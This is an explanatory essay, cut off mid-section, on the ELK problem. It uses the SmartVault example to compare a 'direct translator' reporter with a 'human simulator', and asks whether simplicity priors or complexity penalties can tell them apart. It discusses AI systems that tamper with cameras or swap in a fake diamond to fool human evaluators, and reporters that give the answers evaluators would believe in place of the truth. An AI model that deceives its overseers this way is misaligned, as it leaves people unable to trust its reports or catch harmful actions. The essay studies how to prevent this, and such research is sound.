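# Simplicity priors as tie-breakers among translations of neural network concepts

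## Why several translations fit the same network

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numerical settings, which training adjusts until the network does its task well. As it runs, the network computes many intermediate numbers, called internal variables, whose meanings nobody assigns in advance. To learn what a network has computed about the world, researchers therefore need a translation, which maps each human concept (such as "the diamond is in the room") to a function of the internal variables. Applying that function to the variables' values gives an answer.

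Often more than one translation agrees with everything people can check. A common proposal is to pick the simplest or, in terms of probability, to adopt a simplicity prior, which gives simpler candidates higher initial probability. The proposal has a long history in philosophy and statistics, but its application to neural networks comes mainly from *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, which does theoretical research on AI safety. Researchers usually abbreviate the problem's name to ELK.

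### The SmartVault

Christiano and colleagues set the problem in an imaginary building, the SmartVault, which guards a diamond with many sensors and actuators. People can watch the room through a camera, but they do not know how to work all the actuators, so an AI system operates them. The system's core is a predictor, a trained network that takes camera footage and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts the footage the camera would record if the vault carried out those actions. People judge these predicted videos, another model learns to predict their judgements, and the system searches for actions whose predicted video looks good.

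Some of those actions may look good but be disastrous. They may replace the diamond with a fake, or tamper with the camera so that it keeps showing a diamond after a thief has taken the real one. Either way, a person watching the video sees a diamond on its pedestal. But the predictor forecast the footage correctly, and it could hardly have done so unless its computation included the tampering somewhere. Christiano and colleagues write that the predictor "knows" about the tampering, keeping the word in quotation marks and not formally defining knowledge. They argue that human judgement is enough for now, since nobody would dispute their examples.

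Engineers attach a reporter to the predictor. The reporter is a model that reads the predictor's internal variables and answers questions in human language. They train it on questions that people can answer confidently, such as those about scenes in which a weak AI operates the vault and any tampering is clumsy enough for a viewer to notice. They hope the reporter will keep answering honestly about scenes that no human can follow.

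### Two reporters with the same score

To find out how that hope could fail, Christiano and colleagues assume that the predictor and the human both reason with a Bayes net. This is a diagram of variables with arrows showing which depends on which, plus the probabilities needed to infer some variables from others. The two nets may describe the same world with different variables. The human has a variable for the diamond's location, with values like "inside the SmartVault" or "inside a robber's pack". The predictor might instead have a variable for each point in space, whose value is whatever occupies that point.

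One possible reporter, the direct translator, computes each human variable from the matching predictor variables. To answer a question about the diamond, it runs through the points in space, finds the diamond, and checks which of the human's options covers that position. Another possible reporter, the human simulator, carries over only what a person could observe, namely the video and the actions, and works out the rest by reasoning as that person would. Its answers match what a human would believe on seeing the predicted observations. *Prizes for ELK proposals* describes both reporters as maps from the AI's Bayes net to the human's, and *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) still uses the two terms to explain the problem.

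When a person judges a scene correctly from the video, the direct translator reports what happened, and the human simulator reports what the person would conclude, which in this case is also what happened. Both reporters therefore match every label and have the same loss, the measure of error that training reduces. Mistaken labels would give the human simulator a lower loss, because it reproduces the labeller's mistakes. Christiano and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming perfect labels, but the two losses are still identical.

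Better labels rule out some bad reporters but not all of them. Suppose the labels come from a person who operated the vault and tried to fool the viewers. She knows about a trick that they missed, so a reporter that imitates an ordinary viewer now makes errors. But a reporter that draws the best possible inferences from the human understanding of the world would check for her trick too, and it still scores perfectly. AI assistants might improve that understanding, but the bad reporter can then use the improved version. It will still miss tampering that depends on something humans don't understand even with this help, and no label covers such a case. Christiano and colleagues conclude from these attempts that fit to the data is not enough, and that training needs some built-in preference for one kind of reporter over another.

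*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) gives a formal version of the argument. It defines an answer as honest if the answer names the value that the system considers most probable given what it observes. The evaluator rewards any answer that matches the evaluator's own best guess. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training and the system can learn to predict them, every fully capable system becomes an "evaluation simulator", the paper's more general term for the human simulator. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make them in some other situation, the paper shows only that a training method may produce the simulator if it is indifferent between all the systems that perform optimally in training.

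This second theorem is worded with "may" because it rules out a guarantee of honesty but does not predict dishonesty. It applies only to methods that are indifferent among optimal performers, so it leaves room for tie-breakers that prefer some of them to others. Friedl and colleagues also assume that people and the system share one set of variables, so the tie arises even before anyone has to match two different pictures of the world.

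### A three-bit example

Three yes-or-no variables are enough to describe the problem. Let D = 1 mean the diamond is present. Let S = 1 mean a screen blocks the camera and plays a film of the room with the diamond in it, a trick that also appears in the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*. Let V = 1 mean the video shows a diamond. The video shows a diamond if the diamond is there or the film is playing, so V = D OR S. The predictor computes all three variables, and S = 0 in every training case.

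Translation A maps "the diamond is there" to D. Translation B maps it to V.

| D (diamond present) | S (screen up) | V (video shows diamond) | Occurs in training | A answers | B answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | yes | no | no |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | no | **no** | **yes** |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | no | yes | yes |

With no screen, V always equals D, so A and B give the same answers throughout training. They differ only when D = 0 and S = 1, meaning the thief has the diamond and the film is playing. A corresponds to the direct translator. B corresponds to the human simulator, because a person who sees only the video believes it. The Alignment Research Center makes the same comparison using two worlds with the same predicted video. The diamond is safe in one world and stolen in the other, but the human simulator answers "yes" in both.

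The training cases fix the answers in two of the four rows and leave two rows free, so 2 × 2 = 4 translations fit. Besides A and B, these are "D and not S" and "exactly one of D and S". Suppose someone adds a training case with the screen up and the diamond still in place. The viewer sees a diamond, labels the scene "yes", and happens to be right. That label eliminates the two extra candidates, which answer "no", but A and B both still fit. Only the third row, where the screen is up and the diamond is gone, can separate A from B. A viewer would label that row "yes" as well, this time wrongly, and the label would favour B. So labels that come from watching the video either fail to separate A from B or favour the wrong one.

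### What a tie-breaker does

Two translations tie when they fit all the available evidence equally well, and a tie-breaker is any further criterion that ranks them anyway. In training, it takes the form of an extra cost:

total cost = error on the labelled questions + penalty

A and B have the same error, so the one with the lower penalty wins, however lightly the penalty weighs. Bayes' rule gives the same result in terms of probability. Writing E for the evidence,

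P(A | E) / P(B | E) = [P(E | A) / P(E | B)] × [P(A) / P(B)]

Both translations account for the labels perfectly, so the first factor on the right is 1. The evidence therefore leaves the odds unchanged, and any preference for one translation comes entirely from the prior. A simplicity prior gives the simpler translation higher initial odds. In practice, it might penalize a reporter for the length of its description or the amount of computation it performs.

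If an engineer leaves the penalty out, the bias of the training procedure breaks the tie instead. Gradient descent, the standard procedure that adjusts a network's settings in small steps, will still end up at some reporter, and Christiano and colleagues remark that it is not obvious which.

Besides simplicity, a tie-breaker could reward a reporter whose answers vary between situations that look alike on video, as some of the contest's 197 proposals would. In the three-bit example this favours A over B, because B gives the same answer in all three states where V = 1. The criterion can fail in a larger network. The Alignment Research Center points out that a reporter could use the predictor's internal variables as a source of random numbers to pick a story that fits the video. Its answers would vary a lot but carry no information about the diamond. A useful tie-breaker has to favour the direct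 translator over every rival that fits, including rivals nobody has thought of yet, and favouring A over B in a small example is weak evidence that a criterion will do this.

Even a tie-breaker that reliably picked one translation would not show whether there was a right one to pick. In *The Underdetermination/Indeterminacy Distinction and the Analytic/Synthetic Distinction*, A. W. Moore considers pairs of incompatible accounts that fit all possible evidence equally well. The choice between them is underdetermined if one of them may still be true, and indeterminate if no fact would make one of them right. People use simplicity to choose in both cases, but under indeterminacy, Moore writes, "our choice has nothing to answer to", and someone who chooses differently has made no error and has only given the words another meaning.

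Whether the diamond is in the room is a question of fact, whatever the camera shows. It is less clear whether the same is true of what the predictor believes about the diamond. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) describes the general task as getting from computational facts about a network (such as its structure, weights, activations and history), together with relevant facts about its environment, to its propositional attitudes, such as believing that something is true. In the three-bit case, two investigators who prefer different translations can both have all the computational facts, since each can read every variable in every state. They will agree about every number and disagree only about which one to call "the diamond is there".

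This is hard to see in the table because its columns are already labeled. An investigator inspecting a real network finds three unnamed bits, the third of which equals 1 whenever either of the others does. Calling the first bit D is already an act of translation. Christiano and colleagues similarly acknowledge that they have no precise way to specify the functions the direct translator should apply, or even to show that such functions exist.

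They do suggest some informal signs of knowledge, such as a feature of the network's computation correlating robustly with the thing in the world, and the network predicting well because of this connection. By that standard D is the better candidate, since it matches the diamond in all four states and V fails in one. But confirming the match in the third row would require looking behind the screen, and the tie arose because nobody could. The philosopher W. V. Quine held that the choice between rival manuals of translation is indeterminate, so simplicity can only make it convenient. Others take simplicity as evidence about the network, or as part of what makes a translation correct. The dispute is over whether choosing the simplest translation discovers what the network believes or decides what people will call its belief.

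## How the simplicity of a translation is measured

Researchers must choose a measure of simplicity before they can pick the simplest translation, because different measures can favor different translations. They have used the length of a program in bits, the number of steps it takes to run, the number of gates in a circuit and the size of a network's parameters.

### Description length

The standard theoretical measure is description length, the number of bits it takes to write something down in a fixed language. A translation is a function, so writing it down means writing a program that takes the values of the predictor's internal variables and returns an answer. The length of the shortest such program is the translation's Kolmogorov complexity, K:

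K(f) = min { |p| : program p computes f }

Here f is the translation and |p| is the length of program p in bits. Ray Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin reached this measure independently in the 1960s. Solomonoff wanted a theory of induction, Kolmogorov a theory of information and Chaitin a theory of randomness (Bédard 2025, *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*).

If someone writes a program by tossing a coin for each bit, a particular program of n bits has probability 2^−n of coming up, so each extra bit halves its chance. A simplicity prior based on K therefore gives a translation f an initial probability proportional to 2^−K(f), and a translation 20 bits longer than its rival starts with odds of about a million to one against it. Bédard shows that the probabilities add up to a finite total only if no program is the beginning of another.

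A translation can also reuse parts of the network it translates. The conditional complexity K(f | M) is the length of the shortest program that computes f when given a full description of the network M, whose length is not counted. Suppose a translation needs a 5,000-bit routine for recognizing a diamond from the contents of each point in space. If the predictor already contains that routine, the program can replace it with a pointer of perhaps 30 bits. Christiano and colleagues point out that a predictor needs a good model of human behaviour to forecast it well, so the human simulator may become shorter in a similar way.

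Measuring a translation's simplicity by K(f | M) leaves out the network's own complexity, but this does not change the ranking. Up to small corrections, the length of a joint description of the network M and a translation f is K(M) + K(f | M). Both rivals translate the same network, so K(M) cancels when they are compared, and ranking them by K(f | M) gives the same order as ranking them by the length of the joint description.

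No program can calculate K for every object. If one could, a short search program could use it to compute K for each string in order and print the first one whose K exceeds a billion bits. But the search program might be only a few thousand bits long, and it would itself be a description of that string, which contradicts the string's K being over a billion bits. The length of any working program for a translation is an upper limit on the translation's K, but there is no general way to find out whether a shorter program exists. People who claim that one translation is simpler than another are usually comparing the shortest programs found so far.

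### Running time, and sums of length and time

A short program can take a very long time to run. The running time T is the number of steps a program takes before it outputs an answer. For a reporter, T may vary with the question and the state of the predictor, so a speed penalty has to use an average or a worst case. Christiano and colleagues sketch a penalty equal to the time the reporter spends on each question, and note that it works only if the reporter's parameters control that time. An ordinary network without loops or early exits performs the same operations whatever its parameters are, so every setting of the parameters gets the same penalty.

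The computer scientist Leonid Levin combined the two quantities. His measure, which Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff (2004) describe in *Is Randomness "native" to Computer Science?* as a much finer notion than K, adds the logarithm of the running time to the length:

Kt(f) = min { |p| + log T(p) : program p computes f }

The logarithm has base 2, so doubling the running time costs as much as adding one bit. A brute-force search shows why this exchange rate is natural. Suppose the search runs all programs side by side and gives a program of length n a share 2^−n of the total time. A program that needs T steps then finishes after roughly 2^n × T steps of the whole search, and the logarithm of that number is n + log T. Levin's sum thus measures how long it takes to find a program and run it. (One proposed definition of what a network knows, called L-knowledge, sets an upper limit on this sum.)

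Suppose two reporters fit the labels equally well. The first has a 300-bit program that runs for 2^40 steps, about 18 minutes on a machine that performs a billion steps per second. The second has a 320-bit program that runs for 2^10 steps, about a millionth of a second. The first is simpler by 20 bits if only length counts, but the second is simpler by Levin's sum, which is 300 + 40 = 340 for the first and 320 + 10 = 330 for the second.

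Jürgen Schmidhuber's speed prior, published in 2002, turns length and time into a probability. *The New AI* presents it as a prior based on the fastest way of describing an object instead of the shortest. It rests on a postulate about everything that no method can compute within t steps: the total probability of all such things is at most inversely proportional to t. *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* (2026) gives the formula

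S(x) = Σ 2^−(i + |p|)

where the sum runs over all programs p that output x, and i is the number for which p takes 2^(i − |p|) steps. Solving for i gives i = |p| + log T, which is Levin's sum. The exponent then adds |p| once more, so the program contributes 2^−(2|p| + log T) to the total. Length counts twice and the logarithm of time counts once.

That doubling reverses the result again. The exponent is 2 × 300 + 40 = 640 for the 300-bit reporter and 2 × 320 + 10 = 650 for the 320-bit reporter. The slower 300-bit reporter therefore contributes about a thousand times more probability, even though the prior is named for speed.

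| Measure | 300 bits, 2^40 steps | 320 bits, 2^10 steps | Simpler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 300 | 320 | the 300-bit reporter |
| Running time | 2^40 | 2^10 | the 320-bit reporter |
| Levin's sum | 340 | 330 | the 320-bit reporter |
| Speed prior (exponent) | 640 | 650 | the 300-bit reporter |

Circuit size also combines description and computation. A circuit is a fixed arrangement of logic gates, each performing one elementary operation such as AND or NOT, and its size is the number of gates. A program can state a loop once and run it a billion times, but a circuit needs separate gates for every pass. If the direct translator searches every point in space for the diamond, its program is hardly longer for a billion points than for a thousand, but its circuit is about a million times larger. For such a translation, circuit size behaves much more like running time than like description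 length.

### What training can actually penalize

Gradient descent needs a penalty that is computable and changes smoothly with the parameters, and K meets neither requirement. Engineers therefore use substitutes such as weight decay, which penalizes the sum of the squares of the reporter's parameters, and early stopping, which ends training before the parameters have moved far from their initial values. Christiano and colleagues mention both as possible complexity penalties and use the sum of squares in their pseudocode, though they add that it is probably not the most realistic choice and would need care with the network's architecture.

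Weight decay is an imperfect substitute for description length because it favors small numbers, which often don't have short descriptions. Suppose a reporter multiplies its input by w₁ and then by w₂, with a penalty of w₁² + w₂². With w₁ = w₂ = 1, it returns the input unchanged and the penalty is 2. With w₁ = 10 and w₂ = 0.1, it computes the same function, but the penalty is 100.01. Training can avoid this problem by finding the parameters that give each function its smallest penalty. Even then, multiplying by 1 has a penalty of 2, while multiplying by 0.7316 has a penalty of only about 1.46, although 0.7316 takes more bits to write down.

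An engineer can also restrict the reporter to linear maps, which multiply each internal variable by a fixed weight and add up the results. This restriction separates permitted translations from forbidden ones but doesn't rank the permitted ones by simplicity, so two linear translations that fit the labels remain tied. Researchers have run experiments on what such restrictions change.

### Why a change of language can reverse the ranking

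All the measures that involve description length depend on the language of the description. A program that takes one line in Python may take a page in another language. The usual reply is the invariance theorem, which applies to universal languages, meaning languages that can express any computation and simulate one another efficiently. For any two such languages U and W there is a constant c such that

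|K_U(x) − K_W(x)| ≤ c for every object x

The constant depends on the two languages but not on x. The proof puts an interpreter for W, written in U, in front of the shortest W program for x. This gives a U program for x that is longer than the W program only by the length of the interpreter. Swapping the two languages gives the other half of the inequality. Bédard uses the example of LISP and Python, and remarks that the constant may be large but becomes irrelevant for long enough strings. The theorem also holds for conditional complexity, so it covers K(f | M).

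The lengths of any two particular translations are fixed, so the constant in the invariance theorem can outweigh the difference between them. Suppose one translation needs 300 bits, the other needs 320, and the constant is 1,000. The theorem allows a second language in which the first needs 1,300 bits and the second still needs 320. The odds would change from about a million to one in favour of the first to 2^980 to one against it. Since each length can change by up to 1,000 bits in either direction, the ranking is safe only if the gap exceeds 2,000 bits.

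*Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* (2008) describes how to build a language in which any chosen string has a short program, and the method works for translations too. Suppose the one-bit program 0 stands for the 320-bit reporter, and every other program gets a 1 in front. The new language can still express everything the old one could, but the 320-bit reporter now has a length of 1 bit and the 300-bit reporter has a length of 301.

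This language is obviously rigged, but reasonable languages may also disagree. In a passage that Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff quote, Kolmogorov expects the estimates from reasonable languages to differ by hundreds of bits rather than tens of thousands, which would make the complexity of the text of *War and Peace* practically unique. He also doubts that anyone could single out one language "without explicit arbitrariness". A difference of a few hundred bits hardly matters for a long novel, but it could change which of two translations counts as simpler when they are only 20 bits apart.

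Other authors are less hopeful about the constant. *A Decomposition Method for Global Evaluation of Shannon Entropy* (2016) notes that it can be arbitrarily large in practice, and leaves open whether some natural universal machine would make the values settle faster. *LT^2C^2* (2013) treats the dependence on the machine as a fundamental problem for short sequences. The theorem still supports claims about growth. If one reporter's description lengthens without limit as predictors get larger, and its rival's does not, the rival's description will eventually be shorter in every universal language. But we can't tell from the theorem how large the predictor must be before that happens.

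### Recoding the three-bit example

The choice of variables can have the same effect as the choice of language. In the three-bit example, translation A reads D (the diamond is present) and translation B reads V (the video shows a diamond), while S records whether the screen is up. Now define a fourth variable:

E = D XOR V

XOR gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1, so E is 1 when the video is wrong about the diamond. This happens only when the screen is up and the diamond is gone. E is therefore 0 throughout training.

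Three predictors could forecast the same videos but store different variables. One stores D, S and V, another stores V, S and E, and the third stores D, S and E. All three hold the same information, because D = V XOR E and V = D XOR E. If the language uses 2 bits to name a stored variable and 3 bits to name an operation such as XOR, then reading one variable takes 2 bits and combining two variables takes 2 + 2 + 3 = 7 bits.

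| Variables the predictor stores | Translation A | Translation B | Simpler |
|---|---|---|---|
| D, S, V | D (2 bits) | V (2 bits) | tie |
| V, S, E | V XOR E (7 bits) | V (2 bits) | B |
| D, S, E | D (2 bits) | D XOR E (7 bits) | A |

The odds are 32 to 1 in favour of B in the second row and 32 to 1 in favour of A in the third, even though each translation gives the same answers in both rows for every state. The predictor in the second row is plausible, since a system that forecasts videos might well keep track of what the video shows and whether the video is misleading, and work out where the diamond is only when it needs to.

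The natural reply is that an investigator can't choose a network's variables, because training has already determined what the network computes. If it computes V and E and never D, an investigator who rewrites it with D in place of E is describing a different network that behaves the same way. K(f | M) takes the network M as given, including which variables it computes.

The reply depends on the network having a definite list of variables. A layer of a neural network holds many numbers, and a concept may correspond to one of them or to a weighted sum of several. In the example, D = V − E in all four possible states. An investigator who counts only individual numbers as variables will find V and E in the second predictor but not D, while one who also counts weighted sums will find D there and can read it in one step. A restriction to linear maps has the same result, because it permits both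 translations in all three predictors. The two investigators disagree about which translation of the same network is simpler because they assign different amounts of complexity to a weighted sum.

The reply also assumes that ease of access is related to what the network represents. Reading V takes the second predictor slightly less computation than computing D. That is not obviously a reason to take V as its version of "the diamond is there", since V is 1 in a case where the diamond is gone and E marks that case.

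The first assumption is harder to grant for real networks than the example suggests. Christiano and colleagues observe that people can recognize some of the structures and computations inside large language models, but that quite a lot remains unrecognizable. Where nobody can tell what the network's variables are, referring to them does not yet define a measure of simplicity.

### Tie-breaking and trading accuracy for simplicity

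Once an engineer has chosen a measure, there are two ways to use it. A strict tie-breaker looks first at the loss and compares complexity only between candidates whose loss is exactly equal. A penalty adds the two together:

total cost = loss + λ × complexity

The number λ sets how much error the engineer will accept in exchange for a simpler reporter. The two methods can disagree only when the candidates' losses differ. The strict tie-breaker then selects the reporter with the lower loss, regardless of complexity, while the penalty may still select the simpler one if the difference in loss is small enough.

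Losses and lengths are easier to compare when both are measured in bits. If a reporter gives probability q to the label a person wrote down, its loss on that label is −log₂ q. For example, the loss is 10 bits when q = 1/1,024. With λ = 1 and complexity in bits, minimizing total loss plus complexity is the same as choosing the most probable reporter by Bayes' rule.

Suppose the labels contain 100 mistakes that people predictably make when they watch the video. The human simulator reproduces these mistakes, so they add almost nothing to its loss. The direct translator confidently gives the true answer and loses 10 bits on each one, which puts it about 100 × 10 = 1,000 bits behind. A strict tie-breaker doesn't apply because the losses aren't tied, and under a simplicity penalty with λ = 1 the direct translator must be more than about 1,000 bits shorter to win. If it is only 20 bits shorter,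 two such mistakes are enough to cancel its advantage. Random labeling errors matter less, since neither reporter can predict them and they add to the loss of both.

Raising λ helps only up to a point, because a λ high enough to make up for the labelling mistakes can also favour a very simple reporter that is often wrong. If the direct translator takes 300 bits, the human simulator takes 320, and λ = 60, the 20-bit difference is worth 1,200 bits, which outweighs the 1,000 bits the human simulator gains from the labelling mistakes. But a 10-bit reporter that answers "yes" to every question gains 290 × 60 = 17,400 bits over the direct translator. It would still score better if it gave 1,000 more wrong answers at 10 bits each, since those would add only 10,000 bits.

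Collecting more labels of the same quality makes the problem worse. If people answer 1% of questions incorrectly, 10,000 labels contain 100 mistakes and a million labels contain 10,000. The human simulator's advantage grows from 1,000 bits to 100,000, while the difference in length between the reporters stays at 20 bits.

Christiano and colleagues regard imperfect data as a less fundamental obstacle than the lack of a suitable tie-breaker. They argue that if training prefers the direct translator when the labels are perfect, it will also prefer it when the labels contain few enough errors. The acceptable error rate depends partly on how many labels training needs. A method that learns the direct translator from 10,000 labels can tolerate any error rate well below 1 in 10,000, whereas one that needs a billion labels might require an error rate of about 1 in a billion.

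They suggest several ways to limit the effect of labelling mistakes. The loss could penalize a reporter only when a person judges its answer unambiguously worse than an alternative, so that doubtful cases add no penalty. An AI critic could point out how a label might be wrong, and people could then withhold judgement on that question. Engineers could also look for the few labels that most influence the reporter's answers in confusing situations, and recheck or discard them. In the example with λ = 1, removing 97 of the 100 mistakes would still leave the human simulator 30 bits ahead on loss, more than the direct translator's 20-bit advantage in length. Removing 99 would leave it only 10 bits ahead, and the direct translator would win. But cleaner labels help only if the direct translator is already the simpler of the two.

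## Penalizing complex reporters

The direct translator and the human simulator give the same answers to every training question, so no loss computed from those answers can distinguish them. Christiano and colleagues therefore look for a structural difference in the reporter's parameters or computation that a penalty could detect. The impossibility theorem of Friedl and colleagues concerns training strategies that depend only on behaviour, so it does not rule out a structural penalty. The most obvious candidate is length, because the direct translator looks shorter.

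### Why the direct translator looks shorter

The human simulator's description must include a person's whole model of the world, with their concepts and how they relate, as well as a method for inferring hidden facts from the footage and a way to extract the predicted video from the predictor. The direct translator can leave most of this out because the predictor has already inferred what happens in the vault. For each human concept, the translator needs only a function that computes it from the nodes (variables) of the predictor's Bayes net.

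As an invented example, suppose the person's model contains 1,000 concepts, each with links to 18 others, and each link takes 50 bits to describe. The links take 1,000 × 18 × 50 = 900,000 bits. The inference method and the extraction of the video take another 100,000 bits, so the human simulator needs 1,000,000 bits in total. If the direct translator consults 10 nodes for each concept, also at 50 bits each, it needs 1,000 × 10 × 50 = 500,000 bits, so a complexity penalty clearly favours it.

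Christiano and colleagues suggest widening the gap by training a separate reporter for each narrow kind of question. One reporter might answer only questions about which places contain diamonds, or even a single fixed question. A direct translator for one concept then needs 10 nodes, or 500 bits. The human simulator shrinks much less, because a person deciding whether the diamond is still there may draw on beliefs about cameras, screens, thieves and much else. If the simulator still needs most of its million bits, it is about 2,000 times as long as the translator instead of twice as long.

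This comparison counts the entire human model as part of the simulator's length. If the length measure allows the simulator to refer to a model of people inside the predictor instead, the simulator could be far shorter than a million bits, and the case for the penalty would be weaker.

### Where the two lengths cross

Christiano and colleagues reject the penalty for a different reason. The length of the human simulator depends on the human's Bayes net, which doesn't change with the predictor. The length of the direct translator depends on the predictor too, and they see no obvious limit to how long it could become. If the simulator takes 1,000,000 bits and the translator takes 50 bits for each node it consults, the two are equally long when the translator consults 20,000 nodes.

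| Nodes the translator consults | Direct translator | Human simulator | Shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 100,000 bits | 1,000,000 bits | direct translator |
| 20,000 | 1,000,000 bits | 1,000,000 bits | tie |
| 200,000 | 10,000,000 bits | 1,000,000 bits | human simulator |

The odds change abruptly once the translator becomes longer than the simulator. With 20,001 nodes the translator is only 50 bits longer, but a simplicity prior that halves the probability for each extra bit already favors the simulator by a factor of 2^50, or about a million billion. An engineer who doesn't know the two lengths would have no sign of this change, since both reporters still match all the labels.

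Limiting a reporter to narrow questions delays the point where the translator becomes more complex than the simulator, but doesn't prevent it. Christiano and colleagues imagine a reporter that only has to count the people in a room, attached to a predictor that models the world in terms of low-level physics. The count is fairly easy to define if the predictor represents rigid bodies, but becomes harder to define as the predictor moves to molecules, then atoms, then fields. Once the translator for this single question takes more than a million bits, the penalty favours the simulator.

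A translator can be short even when the predictor is large. The figure of 50 bits per node assumes that every node must be described separately, but a short loop can search any number of nodes that share one format. The translator's description grows only when the match between nodes and human concepts is too irregular for a short rule to cover.

Christiano and colleagues admit that the physics example is not particularly realistic. It also can't continue indefinitely, because the physical world has finite complexity. They think other mismatches could have the same effect. An AI might make long-term forecasts from unfamiliar principles of sociology that never refer to the beliefs of individual people, and someone would have to translate those principles into facts about individuals. They worry most about messy mismatches that a person would not recognize as any kind of abstraction. They also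 consider it plausible that translation is already quite complex for existing deep learning models.

A language model learns from text written by people, so it may pick up human concepts, which would keep the translator short. But human concepts are probably not the best ones for prediction, and a sufficiently powerful predictor might do better by tracking individual molecules of air. The penalty could then work for a range of predictors and fail for more powerful ones, and nobody has shown that this range includes the systems people most need to question.

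The simulator's length may not be fixed either. The Alignment Research Center describes a simulator that imitates people who have help from AI systems, which in turn have helped to train other AI systems. More computing power would let these helpers discover more, and a reporter that imitates their conclusions might need a longer description. If the assisted simulator took 5,000,000 bits, the crossing would move from 20,000 nodes to 100,000.

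This helps only if the simulator's length keeps up with the translator's. Discoveries that people can make with any amount of help may have some maximum description length, even if the computation behind them can grow without limit. If the helpers share parameters with the predictor, a simulator could also get most of what they add by pointing to the predictor. The Alignment Research Center allows that the assisted simulator could be too complex, or could even answer every question correctly, but thinks showing either would require a new argument.

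### Can the translator outgrow the predictor?

If the translator can be arbitrarily long, choosing a better penalty isn't enough. Any training procedure searches only up to some level of complexity, so it can't find a translator above that level. A simplicity prior doesn't help, because its probabilities must add up to 1, which leaves almost no probability for very long reporters.

One defence is that although the translator can be arbitrarily complex, it can't be arbitrarily more complex than the predictor. On this view, a predictor knows a fact only if it behaves differently depending on that fact, because doing so lowers its loss. The translator could then recover everything the predictor knows by repeating the relevant part of the predictor's computation and adding a fixed component that depends on the human's model. Training the predictor and the translator together might therefore not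 be much harder than training the predictor alone.

The phrase "complex relative to the predictor" has caused some confusion because it has two meanings. It can mean the complexity that remains when the reporter can read the predictor's internal state, or the translator's total complexity compared with the predictor's. The defence uses the second meaning. A translator can be complex in the first sense and still be less complex overall than the predictor.

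A more serious objection is that people ask about things the predictor never computes explicitly. A predictor might store the diamond's position and the vault's boundaries without computing whether the diamond is inside the vault, so the reporter has to compute that itself. This extra step is tiny, but other questions need much longer calculations, and there is no limit to the number of questions a person could ask.

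Defining knowledge by its effect on the loss also risks leaving out the facts that matter most. Once the predictor has determined that a screen will cover the camera, events behind the screen may have no effect on the predicted video. The definition then doesn't count them as knowledge, even if the predictor computes them. This is less of a problem when the events can affect later footage. If the screen rips and reveals an empty pedestal, for example, a predictor that ignores what happened behind it will get the later frames wrong.

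L-knowledge is one way to decide which extra calculations count. It limits the sum of a program's length and the logarithm of its running time. The program receives a record of the predictor's run and must either compute the answer or signal that it can't decide, and it must be right whenever it does decide. Without that condition, one of the trivial programs "always yes" and "always no" would give the right answer in any single case, so the predictor would count as knowing everything.

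The limit draws a distinction that most people would draw anyway. Someone who can multiply knows 26 × 37 in a useful sense, although the answer takes a moment to compute, but doesn't know the factors of a number several hundred digits long, even though the number determines them. The question of whether the diamond is in the vault is like the multiplication, and a reporter should be able to answer it. If the limit is low, the translator can ignore the distant consequences of what the predictor computes.

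A person can put an upper bound on the complexity of answering any particular question that has an answer. They break the question into smaller ones until each can be answered from the predictor's own variables, write a program for each step, and combine the programs' lengths and running times. This method doesn't bound the complexity of a reporter that must answer every possible question, since there is always a harder one. It may be enough for the SmartVault, where the owners could list in advance the few questions they care about.

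Such a ceiling would make it feasible to search for the translator, but it would not make the penalty favor the translator. If the predictor takes a billion bits to describe, a ceiling at roughly that length allows a translator of several hundred million bits, while the human simulator still takes only a million.

Engineers could instead try to make the human simulator too complex to fit under the ceiling. They would give the people who write the labels more and more AI help until any imitation of those people exceeded the ceiling, and then search only for reporters below it. But nobody knows how to find the minimum length of a simulator, since it may reach the same conclusions by a shorter route than the people did. Other bad reporters might also fit under the ceiling, including some that are correct in simple scenes and wrong in complicated ones. And if people could answer questions with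 such a powerful procedure, it is unclear why they would still need a reporter.

### Penalties that ignore the predictor

A complexity penalty computed from the reporter alone can also favor the wrong reporter because it doesn't depend on the predictor. Training can be described as a dataset and a prior over reporters, where the labels eliminate some reporters and the prior chooses among the rest. If the same reporters remain for two predictors, a prior that doesn't depend on the predictor will choose the same one for both, even though it may be the direct translator for one predictor and the human simulator for the other.

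An adapted version of the three-bit example shows this. As before, D is 1 if the diamond is present, S is 1 if the screen is up, and V is 1 if the video shows a diamond. The first predictor stores D in slot 1, S in slot 2 and V in slot 3. The second stores V in slot 1, S in slot 2 and D in slot 3. Both predict the same videos.

| Reporter | With the first predictor | With the second predictor |
|---|---|---|
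| Answer with slot 1 | direct translator | human simulator |
| Answer with slot 3 | human simulator | direct translator |

The screen is never up in training, so D and V are always equal and both reporters match every label with both predictors. A penalty that depends only on the reporter must rank the two reporters the same way for both predictors. If the penalty is lower for slot 1, it selects the direct translator for the first predictor and the human simulator for the second. If it is lower for slot 3, these selections are reversed.

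For most pairs of real networks, a reporter trained on one and attached to the other would probably produce nonsense, not the answers of a human simulator. But a single pair like the two above is enough to show that a blind penalty can't work for every predictor. The argument does not show how often such a penalty would fail for the predictors that training actually produces.

The penalty has to use some feature of the predictor that distinguishes D from V. Depending on the predictor in some way is not enough. For example, the conditional complexity K(f | M), the length of the shortest program for a translation f given the network M, depends on the predictor, but the two reporters still tie if both slots are equally easy to name.

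### Penalizing reporters that fit many predictors

Christiano and colleagues propose a feature of this kind. A direct translator is specific to one predictor. It might check for a diamond in the room by testing whether the 38th node equals the 187th, which works only if those nodes represent what the translator assumes they do. Most changes to the predictor would turn the translator's answers into gibberish. The human simulator needs only the nodes that represent the video, so its answers stay plausible when almost everything else in the predictor changes.

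They therefore add a second penalty to the one for complexity or computation:

penalty = log (number of predictors that the reporter works well with)

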